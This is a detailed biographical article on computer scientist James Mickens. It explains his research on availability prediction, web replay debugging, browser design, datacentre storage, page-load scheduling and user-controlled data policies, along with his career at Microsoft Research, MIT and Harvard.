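# James Mickens: career, research and public roles

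## Education and doctoral research on unreliable computers, to 2008

James Mickens is an American computer scientist who works on the security and reliability of large networked systems. When the Harvard Gazette interviewed him in August 2026 for *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he was Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) and a director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, an interdisciplinary research centre at Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) announced his appointment to its Board of Directors in September 2020.

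Mickens grew up in Atlanta. He told Sriraman, in *People of Systems & Architecture*, that before computing he had wanted to build robots, then design buildings, then do chemistry. He said that his building collapsed in a physics simulator as soon as he turned on gravity, and that organic chemistry turned out to be memorisation. His first programming course, in his freshman year, offered what he liked about architecture without the risk of collapse. To Gibson (2016), in *Harvard Portrait*, he described the attraction as the chance to "build things with your mind, without needing a backhoe." He tells the story for laughs and is imprecise about the order of events. In a Reddit question session in January 2015, he said that he declared computer science as his major on reaching the Georgia Institute of Technology, planning to switch if he disliked it, but never did.

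He took his bachelor's degree there in 2001 and his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 2008, according to Harvard University's *James Mickens*. His adviser at Michigan was Brian Noble. Mickens arrived thinking that research was "applied programming", which meant thinking of a program, building it and telling people about it. He said on Reddit that his fondest memory of Noble is that Noble did not fire him during the first two years. He still passes on Noble's advice that every sentence in a paper must serve a purpose or be cut. According to Microsoft's *James Mickens*, two internships at Microsoft Research, in Redmond and in Cambridge, England, persuaded him that he could do research without becoming a professor. He joined the company straight after his doctorate.

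His field was distributed systems, in which separate computers exchange messages to do a shared job. Anyone who opens a web page uses one. The browser asks a server for a first file, which contains the page's text and lists the other files the page needs: pictures, style sheets that set the layout, and programs written in the language JavaScript, which run inside the browser. Those files are often on several servers with different owners. The browser fetches them and runs the JavaScript, which may change the page or request more files. These stages become visible on a slow connection. Mickens described to Sriraman a news page that was blank at first and then showed bare text, because the style sheet had not yet arrived.

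Mickens's dissertation, *Exploiting Host Availability in Distributed Systems*, dealt with systems that, unlike a commercial web server, have no staff to keep their machines running. Older shared file systems relied on a few well-maintained machines, but newer services spread the work over thousands. In the extreme case, every user's computer is also a server, which its owner can switch off at any moment. Mickens studied how such a system can measure the changing availability of its machines (whether, or for what share of the time, each one is online and able to respond) and use that knowledge to become faster and more secure.

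Churn, the coming and going of machines, costs money mainly because of copying. A system can keep replicas, or copies, of each file on several machines in case one fails or leaves. When one of those machines goes offline, the system has to find a surviving replica and copy it across the network to another machine. If the missing machine comes back an hour later, the transfer was unnecessary. Designers could instead keep many spare replicas from the start, but that takes more disk space.

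### Forecasting when a machine will be online

If a system can predict when a computer will leave the network, it can plan for the departure. Mickens and Noble (2006) described a family of methods for making such predictions in *Exploiting Availability Prediction in Distributed Systems*. They presented the paper at NSDI, a networking conference of USENIX, the association that runs leading computer systems conferences, and it became the core of Mickens's dissertation. Earlier models mostly used a cautious average for the whole network. An average is useful for deciding how much spare capacity to buy, but it does not distinguish an office computer at the start of the working day from one at the end.

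RightNow, the simplest of the methods, forecasts that a machine will stay in its present state for every future hour. It needs one bit of memory and suits machines that are nearly always on or nearly always off. A saturating counter adds some tolerance for brief interruptions. The 2-bit version takes the values −2, −1, +1 and +2. It moves up a step when a sample finds the machine online and down a step when a sample finds it offline, stopping at either end. When the value is positive, the forecast is "online". If a machine has been up for a week and then misses one sample, the counter drops from +2 to +1 and the forecast stays the same.

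The History predictor handles regular rhythms, which the other two methods cannot. It stores the last k samples as a string of bits, 1 for online and 0 for offline, and keeps a 2-bit counter for each possible string to track what has usually followed it. Each new sample removes the oldest bit and adds a new one at the end, so every string has exactly two possible next strings (the resulting map is called a de Bruijn graph). To forecast n steps ahead, the program follows the likelier branch n times and reads the last bit of the string it reaches.

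One example is a machine that endlessly repeats the cycle online, online, offline, or 110110110 in bits. The table shows the three methods' one-step forecasts at each point in the cycle, once the counters have settled.

| Last three samples, oldest first | Next sample | RightNow | 2-bit counter | 3-bit History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | offline | online (wrong) | online (wrong) | offline (right) |
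| 110 | online | offline (wrong) | online (right) | online (right) |
| 101 | online | online (right) | online (right) | online (right) |
| Share right | | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

RightNow succeeds only when two neighbouring samples agree, and that happens once per cycle. The counter climbs to +2 during the online samples, drops to +1 at the offline one and climbs again. It never turns negative, so the forecast is always "online", and the machine is in fact online two times in three. For the History predictor only three strings ever occur, and each has a single successor. After a little training it cannot go wrong. (Two bits of history would do for this machine; other rhythms need more.)

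Real machines are less regular. Mickens and Noble give the example of a computer that is online 80% of the time between midnight and noon, with random gaps, and always offline in the afternoon. A 24-hour history has 2^24 possible strings, about 16.8 million, and each random gap produces another string that has rarely occurred before and whose counter has barely changed. Their remedy, TwiddledHistory, averages the counter of the current string with those of all observed strings that differ from it in at most d bits. This tends to cancel the noise and reveal the underlying pattern. Averaging can also reduce accuracy, as it does for the three-sample machine. That machine's strings differ from one another in two places, so d = 1 changes nothing, but d = 2 averages all three counters. Two favor "online" and one favors "offline", so the average is always positive and accuracy falls back to two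 thirds.

The Linear predictor, which comes from signal processing, forecasts the next sample as a weighted sum of the last k samples, using weights that make the error on past data small. To predict further ahead, it feeds each forecast back in as input. It works well for signals that are steady over a few hours but vary over a day, such as the availability of a computer that someone uses during office hours.

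No single method is best for every machine, and a machine's behaviour can change. The Hybrid predictor therefore runs all the others side by side and uses a tournament to choose among them, a design that Mickens and Noble adapted from the circuits that processors use to predict the next branch of a program. Every forecast goes into a queue with the hour it refers to. When that hour arrives, the predictor compares each pair of methods' forecasts with what the machine actually did. If only one was right, a counter moves in that method's favour; otherwise it stays the same. There is a separate tournament for each forecasting distance, since the best method for the next hour may be a poor one for next week.

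### Tests on three networks

Mickens and Noble tested the Hybrid predictor on records that other researchers had gathered by sending machines a short message at intervals and noting which ones replied. One record covered 51,662 PCs on Microsoft's corporate network in July and August 1999. Another covered 321 machines on PlanetLab, a research test network, in the summer of 2004. Both ran for five weeks. Each machine had its own predictor, which trained on two weeks of hourly samples and then forecast the remaining three.

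The predictor was more than 95% accurate one hour ahead for 87.0% of the Microsoft machines and 95.6% of the PlanetLab machines. As it predicted further ahead, the share of PlanetLab machines with 95% accuracy soon fell below a fifth, while slightly more than half of the Microsoft machines stayed at that level for every prediction up to a week ahead. Six days ahead, accuracy was below 70% for 72.5% of the PlanetLab machines and 22.6% of the Microsoft machines.

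To find out why, the two researchers grouped the machines by when they were online. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into regular cycles, to find daily and weekly patterns in each machine's record. About 61% of the Microsoft PCs were online at least 90% of the time, and another 9.8% followed the working week. None of the PlanetLab machines followed the working week, and two thirds of them stayed on or off for long stretches and then switched at random times. The state of such a machine is easy to predict an hour ahead, because it probably won't have changed, but predicting it a week ahead is close to guesswork.

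For a machine that is on nine hours in ten, always forecasting "online" is usually right, so a good part of the accuracy in the Microsoft result depended little on the more elaborate methods. Those methods matter for machines with a regular pattern, but even there they succeeded only partly, because some office computers were reliably off at night but went on and off unpredictably during the day.

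The third record came from Overnet, a file-sharing network whose members typically stayed connected for minutes rather than days. It covered 1,468 machines, sampled every 20 minutes for one week in January 2003. Mickens and Noble removed machines that were absent at the start or end of the week, many of which were nearly always off and therefore easy to forecast. The predictor reached 95% accuracy for fewer than one in ten of the remaining machines.

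Mickens and Noble attributed the poor forecasts to the machines' behaviour rather than to the method. As evidence they used approximate entropy, which measures how much new information the last symbol of a short string adds to the symbols before it. For a machine that repeats online, online, offline, the value for strings of three is close to zero, since any two samples determine the next. With strings of eight, 42% of the Overnet machines scored above 0.3, while most Microsoft and PlanetLab machines scored below it. Among the Microsoft machines, higher entropy went with worse forecasts. This is decent support for the explanation, but not proof. The Overnet record left only 168 samples for evaluation, against 504 in the other tests, and Mickens and Noble advised caution. They also noticed that Overnet as a whole had a daily rhythm that its individual machines lacked, and suggested forecasting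 for groups of machines, which Mickens later did in his dissertation.

### Three uses for the forecasts

Mickens and Noble first used the predictions to place replicas in a simulated distributed hash table. This storage scheme gives every machine and file a number on a large circle and puts a file's replicas on the next few machines after the file's number. The standard version copies files whenever one of those machines leaves or a new machine takes a place among them. The modified version leaves each replica in place until its host departs, then chooses whichever of the next 20 machines is predicted to stay longest. They also included a hypothetical version with perfect information about the future as a benchmark.

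With the Microsoft record, the standard scheme made 215% more copies than the ideal and the modified one 11% more. For PlanetLab the excess fell from 65% to 3.4%. Most of that gain came from leaving replicas alone. To judge by the percentages, the standard scheme made nearly 21 million copies in the Microsoft simulation. A scheme that left replicas alone to the same degree but used no forecasts made about 8.3 million, and forecasts brought this down to 7.3 million, a saving of about 12%. A variant that used forecasts to choose the best of the next 15 machines also raised the chance of finding a given file on PlanetLab from about 95.1% to 99.2%. But using forecasts made the load uneven. Under the scheme with the fewest copies, a tenth of the Microsoft machines held 64% of the files, which is unfair to their owners and useful to an attacker who takes over one of them.

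Forecasts can also help to route messages that wait for a connection. One simulation modelled a remote village that exchanged web requests and pages with a city through three daily buses carrying memory cards, a satellite link that opened for ten minutes every six hours, and an unreliable telephone line at night. Mickens and Noble took an existing routing method that could find the best path if it knew exactly when each link would be up, and gave it their forecasts instead. At 200 messages a day the average delay was 6.7% longer than with perfect knowledge, and at 1,000 a day it was within 16%. Another simulation, based on real records of when laptops and desktop PCs were online, relayed messages through friends' machines. Delays were within about 15% of the ideal under ordinary traffic and 40% worse under heavy load, but always shorter than if messages waited until sender and receiver were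 online together.

The remaining application was to computer viruses. A standard model of the time, due to Kephart and White, describes the infected share f of a network by

df/dt = β⟨k⟩f(1 − f) − δf

where β is the rate at which the virus crosses a link, ⟨k⟩ the average number of neighbours and δ the rate of cure. The infection levels off at f = 1 − δ/(β⟨k⟩). With the values in the paper (β = 0.008, ⟨k⟩ = 30, δ = 0.07) that is about 70% of all machines. But the model assumes that every machine is always on. Mickens and Noble brought in a(t), the share online at time t:

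df/dt = β⟨k⟩(fa)[(1 − f)a] − δfa

The infection term now contains *a* twice, because both the infected machine and its target must be online, while the cure term contains it once. Time offline therefore slows infection more than cure. If *a* stayed at 0.7, the infected share would level off at 58%. In a real office, *a* rises and falls with the working day, and so does the infected share, as other researchers had observed with the Code Red worm.

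On the Microsoft network, the new equation, using forecasts made 24 hours ahead, matched a simulation based on the machines' actual hours much more closely than the old equation did. The same was true in simulations of PlanetLab, even though only 17% of its machines were 95% predictable a day ahead. This was presumably because many errors about single machines cancel out in the total. Mickens and Noble therefore suggested that a company send security updates first to the computers that are always on, since those have the most chances to infect others, and then to offices in time zones where the working day is about to begin.

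## Microsoft Research and the visiting post at MIT, 2008 to 2015

When Mickens finished his doctorate, he knew he liked teaching but was not sure he was ready to be a professor. New professors at American universities usually have a fixed number of years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and must also write grant proposals. Mickens told Sriraman that he thought he could mature more in industry, away from "a ticking tenure clock". He joined the Distributed Systems group at Microsoft Research in Redmond, near Seattle.

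Harvard University says Mickens spent six years at Microsoft Research, while the Berkman Klein Center says seven. Mickens wrote on Reddit that he started in 2008. In January 2015 he still introduced himself as a Microsoft researcher, although he had by then spent six months at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The most likely explanation is that the six-year figure leaves out the MIT visit and the seven-year figure includes it.

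According to MIT's directory of Martin Luther King visiting scholars, his own work in the group covered datacentre-scale storage and JavaScript tools to make web applications faster, more robust and more secure. He started with the web work.

### Mugshot: replaying a bug from someone else's browser

In *Mugshot*, Mickens, Elson and Howell (2010) presented a tool for recording and replaying the behavior of web pages. It logs the unpredictable inputs to a page's JavaScript so that a developer can repeat the same run on another machine. They pointed out that Windows had collected over a billion crash reports, but a crash report is a snapshot of a program's state when it fails and often does not show what led to the failure. Most earlier record-and-replay systems needed a modified operating system or other special software, which few ordinary users would install. Mugshot is itself a JavaScript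 program and runs in an unmodified browser.

The method works because browsers finish running the JavaScript for one event before they handle the next. Two runs that receive the same inputs in the same order will therefore do the same things.

| Input | What Mugshot logs | What it does at replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, keyboard and form events | The event and the part of the page it affected | Generates an artificial event there |
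| Timers | Which function ran, and when | Calls that function at the same point |
| Data fetched in the background | The reply | Supplies the logged reply |
| Images and other files | When each one finished loading | Releases a stored copy at the same point |
| Clock readings | The time returned | Returns the logged time |
| Random numbers | One starting value | Regenerates the same sequence |

To use Mugshot, a developer places a proxy (a relaying server) in front of the website. The proxy keeps copies of the files it sends out and inserts one line at the top of each page so that Mugshot loads before the page's own code. Mugshot then replaces some of the browser's built-in functions. When the page requests the time, the replacement function looks it up, logs it and returns it to the page. Mugshot at first logged random numbers the same way, but games used so many that the logs became bulky,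 so Mickens and his co-authors substituted a simple generator whose first value determines the whole sequence.

Clicks and keystrokes caused more trouble. In Firefox, an event started at the top of the page and travelled down to the relevant button or box, so a listener at the top received every event first. In Internet Explorer 8, it started at the button, where the page's code could cancel it before it reached Mugshot, so Mugshot needed a series of workarounds. In both browsers, artificial keystrokes ran the right code but did not always make the letter appear in the text box. Mugshot therefore also logs the contents of the box after each keystroke and restores them at replay.

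The developer controls the replay with buttons like those of a video recorder, and can stop after any event to inspect the program with ordinary debugging tools. A semi-transparent layer over the page blocks the developer's stray clicks.

Mickens and colleagues tested Mugshot on seven existing programs, including versions of Tetris and Pac-Man, a drawing program and a text editor. Three did not replay correctly in Internet Explorer. Logging did not slow Tetris or Pac-Man, but a space game that ran about 100 timed functions a second slowed by 0.8% in Firefox and 6.8% in Internet Explorer. The slowdowns were small because real programs spend little of their time on the operations that Mugshot intercepts. A test that only read the clock, which is one of those operations, ran 8 to 24 times slower.

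The paper's conclusion gives the size of the logs as 20 to 80 kilobytes a minute. The drawing program, which follows every movement of the mouse, exceeded that range, producing 15.7 kilobits of compressed log a second, or nearly 120 kilobytes a minute. That is still small enough to send over a slow connection.

During the tests the researchers found two real bugs, one in Tetris and one in the drawing program, and Mugshot reproduced both, though two bugs are thin evidence for a debugging tool. Mugshot also cannot record what happens inside Flash movies or Java applets, and it may fail to reproduce a bug that depends on a user's plug-ins or settings. To protect privacy, the researchers said that websites should ask permission before logging, but they noted that any site could already collect the same information. Mickens returned to replay debugging at Harvard with *Reverb* (Netravali and Mickens,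 2019), a debugger that also lets a developer change the code partway through a replay.

### Atlantis: a browser that pages can rebuild

Mickens's next project used several of the browser faults that had complicated Mugshot as examples. In *Atlantis*, Mickens and Dhawan (2011) argued that the standards for web pages had become too complex for any browser to implement properly. A page supplies its text and style sheets but cannot control how the browser interprets them, so if the browser has a bug, the page's developer has to work around it or wait for the browser's maker to fix it.

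Mickens and Mohan Dhawan, of Rutgers University, took their solution from the exokernel, an operating-system design that Frans Kaashoek and others had published in 1995. An exokernel divides the hardware safely among programs and leaves most other decisions to them. The core of Atlantis fetches data from the network, passes on mouse and keyboard input, draws on the screen, stores data, runs code, and keeps websites from tampering with one another. The page can supply everything else. A tag at the top gives the locations of a compiler for the page's scripts, a parser for its markup, and the code that handles layout and events. A page without the tag gets default versions, written in 5,581 lines of JavaScript, which it can modify.

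An attacker can hide a script in a message board post, and the script then runs in other readers' browsers. On Atlantis, the board's developer can filter out anything dangerous by attaching code to the property through which messages enter the page. On other browsers of the time, attaching code to that property broke the JavaScript engine.

Atlantis's trusted core has 8,634 lines of code, including 4,900 for the interpreter that runs pages' scripts. Commercial browsers had millions. The comparison is a little generous to Atlantis, because the count leaves out Microsoft's .NET runtime, which Atlantis also has to trust. Mickens and Dhawan defended this reliance by saying that .NET manages memory automatically and enforces data types, unlike the C++ code in commercial browsers. Atlantis also gives each open page its own small kernel, beneath a master kernel of 358 lines. An attacker who took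 over a page's kernel could draw only in that page's area and could not touch other sites' private data. This claim rests on the design, since the experiments measured speed and ease of modification and did not test resistance to attack.

Atlantis was usually slower than existing browsers. Mickens and Dhawan loaded five popular pages on a laptop that already stored most of the files. Three loaded well within three seconds, the point at which many users become frustrated, according to a market study they cited. Craigslist took about three seconds and Slashdot about four. Internet Explorer 8 was 1.5 to 2.8 times faster on most standard benchmarks, although Atlantis responded to rapid mouse movements about 50% faster. Some of the slowdown came from Atlantis's design, since the interpreter checked types and privileges on every function call, which made calls take 1.7 times as long. Mickens and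 Dhawan expected a better .NET runtime to remove much of the remaining slowdown.

Every page could bring its own browser components, but Mickens and Dhawan expected most sites to use ready-made ones. In response to the concern that developers would face more variation than before, they also argued that a page's author would choose the components and could repair them. A site that wrote its own parser would, however, have to maintain it.

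### Blizzard: one fast disk made of many

*Blizzard* (Mickens, Nightingale and colleagues, 2014) is part of Mickens's work on storage. He and Ed Nightingale, its first two authors, had known each other at Michigan, where they went to the same reading group. The paper was meant to help companies that move ordinary programs, such as databases and mail servers, into a datacentre. These programs are written to use a disk, and the virtual disks that cloud providers offered moved 50 to 250 megabytes a second, while programs written specially for a datacentre's storage could reach more than 1,000.

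Blizzard looks like a normal disk drive to a program, but it usually spreads the data over 64 or 128 disks in other machines. The first version put each stretch of eight megabytes on a single disk, so a program reading a file in order often used one disk while the rest were idle. The final version distributes small consecutive blocks across 128 such stretches on different disks. Sequential reading speed rose from 222 to over 1,000 megabytes a second. That speed depends on a very fast network. An extra delay of five milliseconds reduced the speed by a factor of five to ten.

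Keeping writes in order was the harder problem. A database may record what it is about to change, and make the change only when that record is safe. Between the two steps it issues a flush, which tells the disk to finish all earlier writes before starting any later ones. Waiting at every flush would leave most of the 128 disks idle, so in its faster modes Blizzard reports each flush as complete before the data has reached a disk. It guarantees only that a crash will not change the order of writes.

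To keep that promise, Blizzard gives every write an epoch number, which goes up by one at each flush. One method holds each epoch's writes in memory until the previous epoch's writes are safely on disk. The other sends all writes immediately but never overwrites old data. Each write goes to the next free slot in a log that runs across all the disks, together with its epoch number and a checksum that reveals damaged or incomplete data. The slots follow a scrambled order generated by the rule x → (ax + c) mod m, the same type of generator that Mugshot uses for random numbers. Blizzard can recompute the order after a crash from four stored numbers.

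The table follows an example from the paper, in which a program writes to two blocks, X and Y, with flushes after slots 1 and 3.

| Slot | Contents | Epoch | On disk at the crash? | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, first version | 0 | yes | kept |
| 2 | X | 1 | yes | kept |
| 3 | Y, second version | 1 | no | lost |
| 4 | Y, third version | 2 | yes | ignored |

After restarting, Blizzard goes through the slots in order from its last checkpoint and stops at the first one without valid data, here slot 3. Y goes back to its first version. Blizzard discards slot 4 even though it is intact, because keeping it would preserve a write made after a flush while losing one made before it, which databases rely on never happening.

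The recovered disk holds all the writes up to some epoch R, possibly some from epoch R + 1, and none from later epochs. With an ordinary disk, only the last epoch is at risk because the program waits at each flush, but with Blizzard, several epochs that the program had treated as saved can be lost. The remaining data is consistent, but a shop's database could be missing an order that the shop had already confirmed. Mickens and his colleagues thought many users would accept this in return for speed. For the others, they provided a write-through mode, which reports a write as complete only when it is on disk.

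They simulated 450 crashes, and Blizzard recovered a consistent disk every time, though the amount of data lost varied. With 300 writes of 64 kilobytes each second and a flush after every fourth write, the log method lost an average of 191 kilobytes per crash and the holding method lost 272. But the log method handles irregular writes badly, because it has to read the rest of a block before changing part of it. When writes ranged from four kilobytes to a megabyte and arrived 100 times a second, it lost an average of 54 megabytes, about a hundred times as much as the holding method with a flush every four writes.

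According to the paper's abstract, Blizzard can make unmodified programs two to ten times faster. The researchers measured this in write-through mode, which does not relax the order of writes, and compared 128 disks with one. In the same mode, a simulated mail server ran four times faster on Blizzard than on a local disk. With early acknowledgement, which relaxes the order, it ran nine times faster, and the log method was only 3% slower than that. When 130 simulated users shared 130 disks in write-through mode, at least 85% of operations finished within ten milliseconds, which is comparable to a local disk.

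### Other projects, and the move to universities

Mickens also studied how a browser can keep code from different websites from interfering when it runs on the same page, and how users can limit what a datacentre does with their sensitive data. Microsoft's notice for one of his talks describes Silo, a system that used browser storage to make pages load faster. Another system predicted what a user would do next and prepared the result in a hidden copy of the page. On Reddit, Mickens recalled it mainly for a bug that gave him much trouble with the copies before he traced it to a missing "var".

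In 2014 he went to MIT as a Martin Luther King Jr. visiting professor and joined the Parallel and Distributed Operating Systems group, while remaining a Microsoft researcher. Harvard University dates the visit to the autumn semester, but MIT's directory lists him for the 2014–15 academic year. His Reddit session shows that he was still there in January 2015, but it doesn't show whether he stayed through the spring. He taught at MIT and worked alongside Kaashoek, whom he counted among his role models.

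He told Sriraman that he applied for academic jobs partly because by then he felt more confident in his technical skills. He still thought industry offered a better work-life balance. It also had equipment that few universities could match. The Blizzard prototype had used 1,200 disks, and he said on Reddit that academics find it tricky to run experiments on thousands of machines with real workloads. But he found academic work more meaningful because he could watch his own students go on to succeed, and mentoring interns was no substitute for that. Professors could also choose their own problems, whereas even researchers in industrial laboratories often had to take "suggested directions" from above. In January 2015 he said he would be delighted to see more companies support open research, but doubted that more would do so in ten years' time because companies were so focused on short-term goals.

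## Harvard: faster web pages, control over personal data, and teaching, from 2015

Mickens joined Harvard as an associate professor in the autumn of 2015, when the university was hiring computer scientists quickly. According to Harvard Magazine's *School of Engineering and Applied Sciences Adds Five to Computer Science Faculty*, the number of undergraduates concentrating in computer science had quadrupled since 2007. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's former chief executive, had said in 2014 that he wanted to enlarge the computer science faculty by half, and his gift allowed Harvard to hire Mickens and four others. Two of the four, Boaz Barak and Madhu Sudan, also came from Microsoft Research.

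Harvard University announced on 3 May 2019 that Mickens had tenure and would become a full professor. He held the Gordon McKay chair by September 2020, when the Berkman Klein Center referred to him by that title.

At Harvard, he continued research he had done at Microsoft on making web pages load faster and giving users some control over their data once it is in a datacentre.

### Polaris: choosing what to load first

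Mickens wrote *Polaris* (2016) with Ravi Netravali, Ameesh Goyal and Hari Balakrishnan, all at MIT. The paper starts from a weakness in the way browsers load pages.

A page's first file, its HTML, lists the others in a fixed order. When the browser reaches a JavaScript file, it stops building the page until it has fetched and run that file, because the code might change the rest of the page. It does this even if the code changes nothing that matters. Developers can mark a script as not needing to hold up the page, but 98.3% of the JavaScript files on the 200 popular sites in the study were unmarked. Modern browsers read ahead while they wait and start downloading the files they find. This helps less when one script requests a second, which requests a third, because those requests don't appear in the HTML.

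A browser could load a page more aggressively if it had an accurate dependency graph, a map of which parts of the page must load or run before others. Earlier tools built this graph mainly from the order of the HTML and from which file had triggered each request. The researchers built a tool called Scout, which instead records what each file reads and writes. Scout rewrites the page's code so that every access to a shared variable or page element passes through a wrapper that logs it.

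Scout looks for three situations in which order matters. A script may read a value that another script has written, or it may need to read a value before another file changes it. Two files may also write the same value, as when two style sheets set the colour of the same heading and the later one must take effect. If two scripts have no such connection, the browser can run them in either order.

Scout's graphs had more links than the older ones, 29.8% more for the median page. These additional constraints gave programs more freedom, because a program that has all the real constraints can ignore the order of the HTML, which had been used as a substitute for undetected constraints.

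The Polaris scheduler uses this. The site's owner runs Scout on a page in advance, and the server sends visitors the resulting graph, the original HTML and the scheduler, a JavaScript program that runs in an ordinary browser. This adds about 36 kilobytes to the median page. Polaris first requests the files at the head of the longest chains of files yet to load, and updates the order as files arrive. The order matters because browsers allow a page only six simultaneous requests to any one web address.

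In an invented example, a page needs three images (A, B and C) and three scripts (1, 2 and 3). The images depend on nothing, but the browser can request each script only after the previous one has arrived. Each download takes 100 milliseconds, and two can run at once.

| Time | Images first | Chain first |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 ms | A and B | 1 and A |
| 100–200 ms | C and 1 | 2 and B |
| 200–300 ms | 2 | 3 and C |
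| 300–400 ms | 3 | finished |

Fetching the images first leaves half the capacity idle for the last 200 milliseconds. Starting with the chain keeps both downloads busy throughout, and no order could get six files through in less than 300 milliseconds. (The example is simpler than Polaris, which has the whole graph from the start and can fetch a script before the previous one has run.)

The ESPN home page had the same problem on a larger scale. Firefox requested a few scripts and then queued 32 images. When one of the scripts requested another script, the new request often had to wait behind the images.

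The researchers recorded the 200 sites and loaded the copies in Firefox over simulated connections with speeds of 1 to 25 megabits a second and round-trip delays of 25 to 500 milliseconds. The browser's cache was empty except in tests of caching. Polaris cut load time by 34% for the median site and by 59% at the 95th percentile. It helped most when delays were long. At 12 megabits a second, the average saving was 10.1% with a 25-millisecond delay and 35.3% with a 200-millisecond delay.

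The gain also depended on the page. Apple's home page had almost no chains, and on fast connections Polaris loaded it 1–2% more slowly than Firefox did alone. Polaris saved little time on eBay for returning visitors, because their browsers had already stored most of its scripts. All 200 sites in the sample avoided two JavaScript features that Scout could not handle, so the sample was not quite representative of the popular web.

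Another obstacle was that each site had to adopt the system itself. In *System loads webpages 34% faster by fetching files more effectively*, an announcement from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Netravali hoped that browsers would eventually build the system in.

### When is a page loaded?

The Polaris results counted a page as loaded when all the files that the original version fetched had arrived. That is easy to measure, but visitors also care about how soon something appears on the screen. Firefox without Polaris showed something sooner, because Polaris drew the HTML in large pieces.

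Netravali, Nathan and colleagues (2018), in *Vesper*, proposed a different definition, again with Mickens among the authors. A page is loaded when everything in the first screenful is visible and the code behind its buttons and boxes works. A search box that has appeared but does not yet suggest completions is only half ready, and the measure scores it that way:

R = ½F + ½V

F is 0 until the element's code works and 1 afterwards, and V is the share of its drawing steps that the browser has completed. Adding up the elements, weighted by their area on the screen, gives the readiness of the page, R(t), at each moment. The Ready Index then measures how much is missing and for how long:

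Ready Index = ∫ (1 − R(t)/R(T)) dt

The integral runs from the start of loading to T, a time by which the page is certain to be ready. Suppose two pages become fully ready after four seconds. If the first is completely unready until then, its index is 4. If the second is half ready from one second to four seconds, its index is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, and most people would rather use it.

In tests of 350 popular sites over a 12-megabit connection with a 100-millisecond delay, the median page took 6.1 seconds to load by the traditional measure, which waits even for files the visitor cannot yet see. The first screenful was visible after 2.9 seconds and usable after 3.9. The researchers then changed the Polaris scheduler to prioritise the files that make the first screenful usable, which cut the median time until that screenful was fully usable by 32%.

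*Oblique* (Ko, Mickens and colleagues, 2021) addresses a privacy problem in tools that speed up web pages on phones. Many of these tools analyze a page on an intermediate server and tell the phone which files to fetch early. Most of them need the site to hand over data that encryption would otherwise protect. A site can run the analysis on its own servers instead, but then it has more administration to do and more machines to pay for. Oblique lets an outside company do the analysis without seeing the decrypted data. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with placeholders instead of actual values. Ko and colleagues found that, for popular sites, Oblique also cost less in rented servers.

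### Riverbed: rules that travel with the data

People who store notes or photographs with an online service usually have to trust it to handle them as promised. Wang, Ko and Mickens (2019) designed Riverbed, a system in which users set the rules for their data and can check that the server is able to enforce them. Frank Wang was at MIT and Ronny Ko at Harvard.

Information flow control, a long-established technique for this, attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data can go. But programmers had to design the labels and work out how they related to one another, and Wang and colleagues knew of no large web service that used the technique. Riverbed replaces the labels with a short policy file for each service.

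| Entry in the policy | What the user decides |
|---|---|
| Aggregation | Whether the service may combine the data with other people's |
| Persistent storage | Whether it may save the data to disk |
| Allowed network addresses | Which other servers may receive the data |
| Trusted server software | Which system software the server must be running |

Few people would want to write such a file, so the researchers expected consumer groups to publish ready-made ones. A proxy, which is a small program on the user's device, attaches the policy to every request.

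Before it sends any data, the proxy checks the server with the help of trusted hardware, a chip that lets a remote user verify which software a machine is running. When the server starts up, each piece of software computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the next piece before running it, and the chip adds the fingerprint h to a running total r:

new r = SHA1(old r, followed by h)

SHA1 is a standard function that turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Software can change the total only by adding to it, so a server that has loaded something untrusted cannot reset the total to hide it. The proxy sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and the total with a secret key that never leaves it, and the server returns the signature with a list of the fingerprints. The proxy recalculates the total from the list and checks that it trusts everything listed. Because the random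 number is different each time, the server cannot reuse an old answer.

The check covers the operating system and Riverbed's modified interpreter for the programming language Python, but not the service's own code. Companies often keep that code secret, and a fingerprint of code that outsiders haven't read would not reassure them. Instead, the interpreter monitors the code as it runs. It marks a user's data on arrival, along with anything the program computes from it. If the program tries to save or send marked data somewhere the policy forbids, the interpreter shuts it down.

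On its own, this would mean that a single user who forbade aggregation could soon bring the service down for everybody, because the programs are not written to handle the policies. Riverbed avoids this by running a separate copy of the service, which the paper calls a universe, for each set of compatible policies. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob share a universe because they both allow aggregation, while Charlie, who doesn't, has his own.

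Wang and colleagues tried three existing Python programs, a small imitation of Twitter, a file-backup service and a system for sharing data between peers. The backup service ran without changes, while the other two needed some work on their database or network messages. Response times rose by 1% to 10%, so users would have noticed little difference. Loading a Twitter-style timeline, for instance, took 252 milliseconds instead of 229. Checking the server took 846 milliseconds, but the proxy repeats the check only once a day.

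Memory use is the larger overhead because it grows with the number of active universes. On a server with 16 gigabytes, the Twitter clone ran short of memory at 256 universes and slowed down as the machine moved data to and from disk. A service that promises every customer complete separation would need more machines, while one whose users all choose the same few policies would hardly be affected.

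Riverbed also relies on a good deal of trust. Its chip cannot stop a datacentre operator from reading the server's memory directly, and the system cannot stop a programmer who sets out to evade it. For example, a program could test whether a user is over 40 and write down a 1 or a 0. The interpreter leaves the digit unmarked because it doesn't come from the user's data, but the digit still reveals whether the user is over 40. The researchers assumed that companies would write careless code rather than dishonest code, partly because privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation punish deliberate evasion. A company can also refuse customers whose policies are too strict, though it would then have to state openly what it wanted to do with the data.

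Deletion is another weakness. The Berkman Klein Center describes one line of Mickens's research as giving users proof that a service has completely deleted their sensitive information. Riverbed can easily delete Charlie's data by destroying his whole universe, but Bob shares his universe with Alice. In the published paper, Riverbed deleted Bob's universe if he changed his policy, which would also have deleted Alice's data. USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2019) corrected this to deleting only Bob's data, using application-specific methods. Deletion for anyone in a shared universe therefore still depends on the service keeping track of where it stored that person's data.

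### Machine learning against malicious installers

Mickens has also used machine learning in his security research. He worked with Xueyuan Han of Harvard, Margo Seltzer of the University of British Columbia and others on a system that detects attacks hidden in software installers. *SIGL* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2020) first described the system, and rankdblp's publication index, *James W. Mickens*, lists the paper under the 2021 USENIX Security Symposium.

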